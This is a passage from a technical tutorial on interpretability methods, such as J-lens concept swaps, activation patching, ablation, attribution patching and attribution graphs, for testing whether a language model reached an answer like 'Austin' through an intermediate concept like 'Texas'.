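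Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector for the original concept, $v_t$ the one for its replacement, and $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The procedure reads how much of each vector the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and writes the result back:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c)$$

$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the two amounts even when the vectors overlap, and $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged. If an activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 5 units of $v_{\text{spider}}$ and adds 5 of $v_{\text{ant}}$. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

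Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations at every position, it answered "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the correct intermediate result. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

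The vector for "spider" might already contain some "eight", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate result worked about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model was using that result before it had worked out the answer.

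They also checked whether the result depended on using the J-lens to find the concepts. For 90 two-step prompts, they split each of the averaged directions described above into its J-space component, which held only 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged direction | 61% |
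| Remainder of the averaged direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

Activations can also reveal longer chains of intermediate results. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

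The swaps were much less reliable on some subjects than on others. In a test of 16 question types, such as the capital or the language of a given country, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words worked in none of 48. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept appeared only weakly in the J-lens. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes a sum, and somewhat stronger evidence about how it answers a question on countries.

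### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content by deleting the activation's component along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the components for words among the model's top ten predictions to avoid simply deleting the answer.

When the intervention covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction suffered much less. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

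Scores also fell well below Haiku's on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions often ask for a single fact. So losing the answer to the Dallas prompt under this treatment isn't enough to show that a model used two steps. Deleting ten concepts at once also doesn't show which ones mattered, so swapping a single named concept is more informative about one output.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

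A model can represent something clearly without using it for the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as the author instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted the French sentence. Across eight passages, the language was readable about equally often in all the tasks, but only some of the answers depended on that representation.

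This could easily happen with Texas. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that a model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" looks up many facts about Jordan when it reaches his name, including basketball and Chicago, before reading the words that determine which one it needs. A model that reads "Dallas" may likewise look up Texas whatever the question. The investigator should also look for Texas on a prompt that doesn't need the state, such as "The main airport serving Dallas is". If Texas is just as readable there, its presence on the original prompt is weak evidence that the model used it. Finding Texas at the end of the prompt is stronger evidence than finding it at "Dallas", but the Spanish result shows why even that isn't proof.

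The opposite error is to miss something that the model does use. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. Gurnee and colleagues found essentially no numbers in the J-lens during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but it put the count in a form the lens can read only when it was asked for the length.

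Another method of reading activations may find what the lens misses. The researchers built a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. In a separate test, the model continued a passage in the right tense although "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. An investigator who doesn't find "Texas" with a lens should therefore also try a probe before concluding that it is absent.

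### What J-space dependence shows about one input

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks flexible if they need the J-space and automatic if they don't. This distinction might be used to test how a model produced a single output. On the Dallas prompt, the investigator would replace Texas with California in the J-space. If the answer became "Sacramento", the model presumably worked through the state, and if it stayed "Austin", it presumably used the direct association.

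If a swap leaves the answer unchanged, that shows little. Even on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, 30% of the swaps on two-step prompts failed. In some of those cases the model may have used a shortcut, and in others the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's own representation. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers had no independent record of which route the model took on each prompt.

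A change to "Sacramento" would be better evidence, but it could have another explanation. Nanda suggests that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach Paris without first identifying France, by combining a general sense of Frenchness with the fact that the question asks for a capital. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer even though there was no intermediate step. If so, swapping Paris should work about as well as swapping France in the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, swapping Paris worked much less well, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

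Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced several of the main findings. But their results differed on two-step factual questions, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained pairs, like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. The Dallas and Austin example is likely to have the same problem, since Texas and its capital are also closely related. The investigator should therefore run both swaps and compare the layers at which they work. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed on Qwen, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

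A successful swap supports the conclusion that this answer depended on Texas in a form that many later parts of the model can read. It wouldn't show that the model reasoned deliberately. Naming the language of a passage seems to take only one step, yet it depends on the J-space. Du and colleagues found that, in their small models, memorised answers can also depend on an intermediate fact. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

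The researchers list several other limits:

- The lens only has vectors for single tokens. When the hidden step was photosynthesis, the best it could offer was "phot". An extension that builds vectors for whole words handles such cases better, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.
- A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them to one another.
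- Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.
- The lack of readable content in the first third of the layers may be a fact about the model or a failure of the lens.

Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but expects many false positives and so recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The other invited commentators mostly discuss whether the J-space resembles conscious access in humans. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see a close match in how the J-space separates flexible from automatic tasks. Patrick Butlin and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that a language model may consist of many circuits of varying sophistication instead of distinct modules around a shared workspace.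 If they are right, there may be no sharp line between deliberate and automatic routes for a test to find.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

The two-step account also predicts that Texas will appear in an earlier layer than Austin. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four steps from the MQuAKE benchmark. They kept the questions for which a model got both the final answer and every component fact right. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could read each entity, both at the end of the subject's name and at the end of the question.

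On two-step questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order on average: the bridge (the intermediate answer) became readable at the subject's name around layer 4.6, and the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

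The averages are not very robust. When the researchers kept only the 10% of Patchscopes text most similar to the question, the gap on four-step questions shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers, depending on how they applied the filter. In GPT-J, the first bridge still came well before the answer on those questions, at layer 5.4 versus 9.5.

The case-by-case figures for Llama 3 are more useful than the averages for judging a single output. Among questions where both entities were readable, the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge in 37.2% of two-step cases, 46.0% of three-step cases and 69.8% of four-step cases. So even where the average order is as expected, the order is reversed in more than a third of individual cases.

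Liu and colleagues think the model recalls likely answers directly from the context at the end of the question, alongside any step-by-step work. They compare this to intuition. But Patchscopes could also be picking up common answers by chance in the shallow layers, or failing to detect an intermediate result that is already there.

To test whether the early recall mattered, they replaced individual activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing shallow-layer activations at the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the subject's name. In Llama 3, it had much less effect than replacing those at the subject's name. An answer can therefore be readable early without contributing much to the output, so seeing "Austin" before "Texas" on the Dallas prompt wouldn't show that the model had skipped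 the state. The layers at which changing Texas or Austin alters the output are better evidence of the order in which the model used them.

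## Swapping activations to test what the answer depended on

The J-lens swaps work only for concepts that the lens can read. Activation patching is more general. The investigator copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes, without needing to know beforehand what the activation represents.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend comparing two prompts that differ in one key respect. For the Dallas prompt, the investigator would:

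1. Choose a contrasting prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", which the model completes with "Sacramento". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Run the model on the Dallas prompt again, but replace one activation with the one from the same place in the Oakland run. The later layers then compute their results from the replaced value.
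4. Measure the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento".
5. Normalise the result, and repeat for other layers, positions and components.

Normalising puts results from different prompts on the same scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Oakland}}}{LD_{\text{Dallas}} - LD_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 5 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Oakland prompt and 0.5 in the patched run. The score is then (0.5 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved the output halfway from one prompt's result to the other's. A score of 1 means the patch did not change the logit difference.

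Some patches are bound to work and so reveal little. Replacing the residual stream at "Dallas" before the first layer is the same as changing the prompt, and replacing it at "is" after the last layer just copies the answer. The informative patches are in between. If patching at "Dallas" affects the answer up to layer 10, and patching at "is" starts to affect it at layer 12, some attention head has probably moved information from the first position to the second. But these patches alone don't show whether that information was Dallas, Texas or Austin, since all three differ in the Oakland run.

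Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when only the wrong answer's logit falls. A patch that merely disrupts the Oakland run will weaken "Sacramento" and may look as if it partly restored "Austin". The investigator should therefore also look at the two logits separately.

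The method became widely known through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Jesse Vig and colleagues had used similar interventions in 2020 to study gender bias. Causal tracing corrupts the subject's name with random noise instead of using a contrasting prompt. Saynova and colleagues used it to compare factual recall with guesswork. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer contrasting prompts, partly because the results of causal tracing are very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng's team used, a model can still recover the right answer.

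### Damaging a good run and restoring a bad one

Noising means copying Oakland activations into the Dallas run to see which of them damage the right answer, "Austin". This tests whether the activations they replace were necessary for the answer. Denoising means copying Dallas activations into the Oakland run to see which of them restore "Austin". This tests whether the copied activations are sufficient for the answer, given everything the two prompts share.

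Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. If the prompt is two random words, restoring the head alone doesn't bring the completion back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does, because its restored value already reflects both words. Denoising can therefore find a late step in a circuit and miss the earlier ones. On the Oakland prompt, restoring a late activation that contains Texas might produce "Austin", but this wouldn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

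Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions measure different quantities. Denoising measures the effect that a component has while the rest of the model is processing the contrasting prompt. Noising measures that effect plus an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{damaged}} + Y_{\text{contrast}}$$

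Here $Y$ is the output measure in each of the four runs. If the effects of the component and the rest of the model are additive, the interaction is zero.

The direction of the swap matters more when the prompts are less alike. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, both directions gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 Small's attention heads (a correlation of 0.996). On a name-completion task, the correlation was 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with different names was only 0.15. Anyone who reports that a head was "important" should therefore say which direction they tested and which contrasting prompt they used.

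### Path patching

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the replaced activation. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from that activation. It can show whether an early component affects the output through a particular later one or by a separate connection.

Suppose damaging an MLP at "Dallas" reduces the score for "Austin", and a head at "is" also affects that score. The MLP might pass information about Texas to the head, or the two might contribute independently. To test this, the investigator can change the signal from the MLP to the head while leaving the MLP's other outgoing signals alone. If this has as large an effect as damaging the MLP, the MLP affects the score through the head.

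### What the contrast and the replacement value test

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the city, the state and the capital, but the request is still for a capital. To find the components that handle that request, the investigator could keep Dallas and replace "capital" with "governor". Components that do the same thing on all three prompts won't show up in either test, even if the answer depends on them.

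Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts to explore and a wider range to test a finished explanation. For example, someone who thinks they have found the whole state-first route should replace everything outside it with activations from varied prompts and check whether the model still answers "Austin".

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a specific alternative. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. These methods aren't interchangeable, because they can change the activation by very different amounts.

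*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) puts these methods on a common scale. The paper studies neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between them. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, well past the value for "false". If the two activations are 11 and 9, the same ablation is a dose of −10. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are close together. The investigator therefore doesn't control the dose on a given prompt, and a large effect from zero ablation may come from a value that the model never normally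 produces.

### When either route would be enough

The hardest case for patching is one in which the model has two routes to the answer and either would suffice. Let $g$ be the general route and $s$ the shortcut, each 1 when active and 0 when not, and let the output be

$$Y = \min(1,\; g + s)$$

On the original prompt, the general route and the shortcut are both active, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 1. An investigator who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the output to 0. From there, restoring either one brings the output back to 1, so an investigator can find both by denoising.

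The gradient also misses them. It measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. At a sum of 2, a slight change in $g$ or $s$ doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero.

With only two routes, the investigator can run all four combinations. The table gives the output and the interaction, calculated with the formula above, for several ways the routes might combine.

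| How the routes combine | Both active | General only | Shortcut only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general route counts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the shortcut counts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If either route is enough to produce the answer, it makes little sense to ask which one produced it. It is more accurate to say that both were active and each was sufficient.

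Swapping an activation can reveal an effect that deleting it would miss. Suppose "Austin" and "Sacramento" are scored by the same formula, and the investigator replaces Texas with California in the general route. The shortcut still gives "Austin" a score of 1, but the general route now gives "Sacramento" a score of 1 too. The difference between the two scores falls from 1 to 0, whereas deleting Texas would have left it at 1. This is a good reason to use a contrasting prompt with a definite rival answer.

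Automated methods have the same weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a test on a tiny transformer that computes this function. The paper's method, ACDC, tries deleting connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It deleted the first of the two inputs because the second was still there to produce the output, and then had to keep the second. A gradient-based method found neither input. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a more general argument that methods based only on noising can't fully recover circuits of this kind.

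### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component from a real model, other components can partly compensate for it. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found that a few attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, backup heads did more of the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in another model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite their estimate that the compensation replaced about 70% of what the removed component had contributed, which leaves only about 30% of its effect visible.

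In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect in the GPT-2 circuit. Removing three name-mover heads reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

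One method for finding backup heads measures the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after the name mover heads have been removed. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Across other circuits, the scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (an average rank correlation of 0.12).

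On the Dallas prompt, the investigator could remove the state-first route and look for heads that then matter more, but these heads may have contributed little to the original answer. Holding possible backup heads at their original values better tests what produced that answer, because it stops them from compensating. However, freezing the heads that carry Texas forward would hide the effect of removing it.

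Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is a counterweight that was there all along. In the intact model, some components push against a signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. The researchers write a component's contribution as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

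where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the main signal and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a flat line followed by a jump. A counterweight produces a straight line with a negative slope.

The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of intermediate doses well. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, apart from a check on GPT-2's name-completion circuit, where seven of ten heads fitted the pattern.

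The proportional account fits Gong and colleagues' results reasonably well, since the backup heads in GPT-2 were already contributing before the removal and contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. But the signal may not reach the backups directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) reports that cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backups didn't reproduce the backups' response. Other heads, which normally suppress the predicted word, responded differently.

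Whichever account is right, a small drop after removing one component is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

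Here $M$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, $a$ is the activation, and $\delta$ is the change that a real patch would make to the activation. If a patch would raise an activation by 2, and $M$ rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated change in $M$ is 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change, which often isn't true. If the output is $a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. But the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is only 4.

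In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. Earlier corrections had looked at the curvature of the patched component itself, which had almost no correlation with the curvature that mattered (0.04). Their own correction adds the next term in the Taylor series:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

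The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the $a^2$ example, adding the extra term of 4 gives the exact answer of 8. A second backward pass gives the product of $H$ and $\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. For large changes, the researchers divide the patch into several steps and correct each one.

The table shows some of their results. The error is the average for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

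| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, choosing a later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, completing names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, completing names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

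The correction worked very well on some tasks, but it barely helped with factual recall, the task closest to the Dallas example. On Pythia, a single correction made the results worse. The factual tests replaced one word with a random token, which is a more drastic change than replacing Dallas with Oakland. In a separate test with sensible replacements, the correction reduced the error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia.

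Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the extra term divided by the size of the original estimate. A high score means the estimate may be unreliable. In one test on Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect on name completion, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

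A better approximation cannot solve the problem of redundant routes. When either route is enough, removing one has no effect, so an estimate of zero is correct, but that effect doesn't measure whether the route was active. Taking the gradient in the run where both routes are off does find them, because the output there rises by 1 for each unit of $g$ or $s$. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a large effect of this kind in models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, where removing a group of components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual effects predicted.

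A few exact patches can improve the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) relies on the tendency of errors on one prompt to be in the same direction. The method measures a small sample of components exactly, adds their median error to every unmeasured estimate, and spends the rest of the budget on exact patches for the components with the largest estimates. On single prompts in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with spending the whole budget on the largest estimates. Average effects are again much easier to estimate accurately than effects on single prompts. For averages over many factual prompts, a correction using errors learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75–79%.

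For a single prompt, exact patching is often feasible. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so testing each one at the end of the Dallas prompt takes about 5,000 short runs. Gradients are more useful when the units are individual neurons, but the investigator should still confirm the most important estimates with exact patches.

### Learning which components to keep

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues, in *Matryoshka Attribution*, proposed learning the ranking directly. Their method gives every component a score, initially zero, and then repeats these steps:

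1. Pick a pair of contrasting prompts and a random budget, such as 50 components.
2. Use the scores to decide how far to keep each component's normal activation, so that the amounts kept add up to 50. Fill in the rest of each activation from the contrasting run.
3. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores to improve it.

Because the budget keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for both small and large circuits. The top 10 components are always among the top 50.

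On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark averages the normalised logit difference over circuits of different sizes, so a score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer, so a very high score doesn't mean that the circuit closely matches the model. Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark also gives most weight to large circuits, and they introduced another measure that rewards small ones.

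Removing many components at once should help expose redundancy. But the training doesn't reward keeping a second route if the first already produces the answer, so the ranking may still undervalue one of them. The scores also come from a whole dataset, so to study the Dallas prompt, an investigator would probably have to train on close variants of it, and the model may answer some of those by a different route.

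### Moving the bridge entity between contexts

Two recent designs deal with two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a model represents the bridge entity, the answer to the first step, in the same form whatever leads to it. For the Dallas prompt, the equivalent test would replace the activation that represents Texas with the one from "Muleshoe is in the state of". If the model still answers "Austin", its second step can use a representation of Texas that didn't come from Dallas.

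The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on many two-step questions. By layer 5, a lens could read the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. They replaced the activation there with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact. The model might have passed this test without using the activation, so they also replaced it with random noise, which made the model fail. They then replaced the activation for the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, to rule out an answer already computed elsewhere.

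Early in training, the model answered its training questions correctly but usually failed after the replacement, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Its success rate after the replacement later rose along with its accuracy on new two-step questions. This supports the test, because its results tracked a change from memorisation to a more general route within one model. But the model was small and its data artificial, so the change may be less clear-cut in a large language model.

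Using the general route, the model could handle a new first step, but it failed when the second fact had never served as a second step in training, even though it could answer a question about that fact alone. So a successful replacement on one question is weak evidence that the model can combine any two facts it knows.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried a stricter test in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They took the result of the first step and inserted it where the model would normally read the bridge entity as an input word. This failed completely on new combinations. It worked after they added training examples in which the model repeated the name of each bridge entity, and those examples also let the model answer new two-step questions.

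But success on new questions didn't mean that the model took two steps. In a simplified model, Lin and colleagues showed mathematically that this training creates a direct association between the first entity and the answer, even though the two never appear together in training. A model could therefore associate Dallas directly with Austin because it had learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This association would be a shortcut because it skips the intermediate step through Texas, but unlike a memorised pair, it would work for new cases.

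### Heads that carry the bridge entity

In *Bridge Routing Heads* (October 2026), Kim, Choe and colleagues looked for the attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B that carry the bridge entity towards the answer. They used questions in five languages and kept only those where the model knew both component facts and failed when the question omitted the first entity or the first relation. This rule would exclude the Dallas prompt if the model also answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of Dallas.

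They then used gradients to estimate how important each head was in three conditions. The Dallas versions would be:

- **First step:** "Dallas is in the state of"
- **Both steps:** "The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
- **Second step:** "The capital of Texas is"

A head that carries the inferred state, Texas, should matter in the first two conditions but not when the prompt already names Texas. The researchers standardised the scores across all heads, then added the first-step and both-step scores and subtracted the second-step score. A head that scores 2 for the first step, 3 for both steps and 0.5 for the second step gets 4.5, while one that mainly helps to recall capitals, with scores of 0, 3 and 3, gets 0.

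They took the top-ranked heads shared by all five languages and tested each by mean ablation. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Ablating all the general heads together made the right answer 2.3 to 8 times less likely (geometric mean), depending on the model and language. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced its probability by at most about 5%.

Strengthening the heads could also correct wrong answers. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, then doubled the output of the general heads. This corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, while doubling random heads corrected averages of about 10% and 5%. In the corrected cases, the model already contained the facts, but they had too little effect on its answer.

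The evidence that these heads specifically carry a bridge entity is weaker than the evidence that they matter. The ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the score for the full two-step question, so the other two conditions changed it little. The group ablation used only two-step questions, so the heads may matter just as much for single facts. For the Dallas prompt, an investigator could check this by ablating the same heads on "The capital of Texas is". If "Austin" becomes as unlikely as it does when they are ablated on the Dallas prompt, the heads probably help to recall the capital rather than carry Texas.

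## Drawing an attribution graph for one prompt

Patching shows how much a component matters, but the investigator has to choose which component to patch and then work out what it represents. An attribution graph covers a single prompt more broadly, showing which features were active and how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. On the Dallas prompt, it can show both a path through Texas and a direct path to "Austin". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

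### Replacing the MLPs with features

Individual neurons are hard to label, so the first step is to train a substitute for the MLPs whose units are easier to understand. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output. It has far more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and these units are its features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

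$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's true output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ to minimise

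$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate estimates. The second penalises active features, and roughly counts them because tanh levels off at 1. The constant $c$ controls how quickly tanh levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours fewer active features over accuracy.

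The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a small 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active and an error of 11.5%.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top predictions matched about half the time. Small errors in early layers add up, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer without further adjustment.

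### Making the copy exact for one prompt

The adjusted version, called the local replacement model, applies to one prompt only. To build it, the investigator:

1. Runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, which are the weights that each head gives to each position. The investigator also records the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream when it rescales it.
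2. Fixes the attention patterns and these divisors at their recorded values.
3. Adds an error node at every layer and position, which supplies the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. If one number in the output should be 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the error node adds 2.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. A transcoder can also learn to produce the right outputs through different steps from the original model's.

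### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times the effective weight between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

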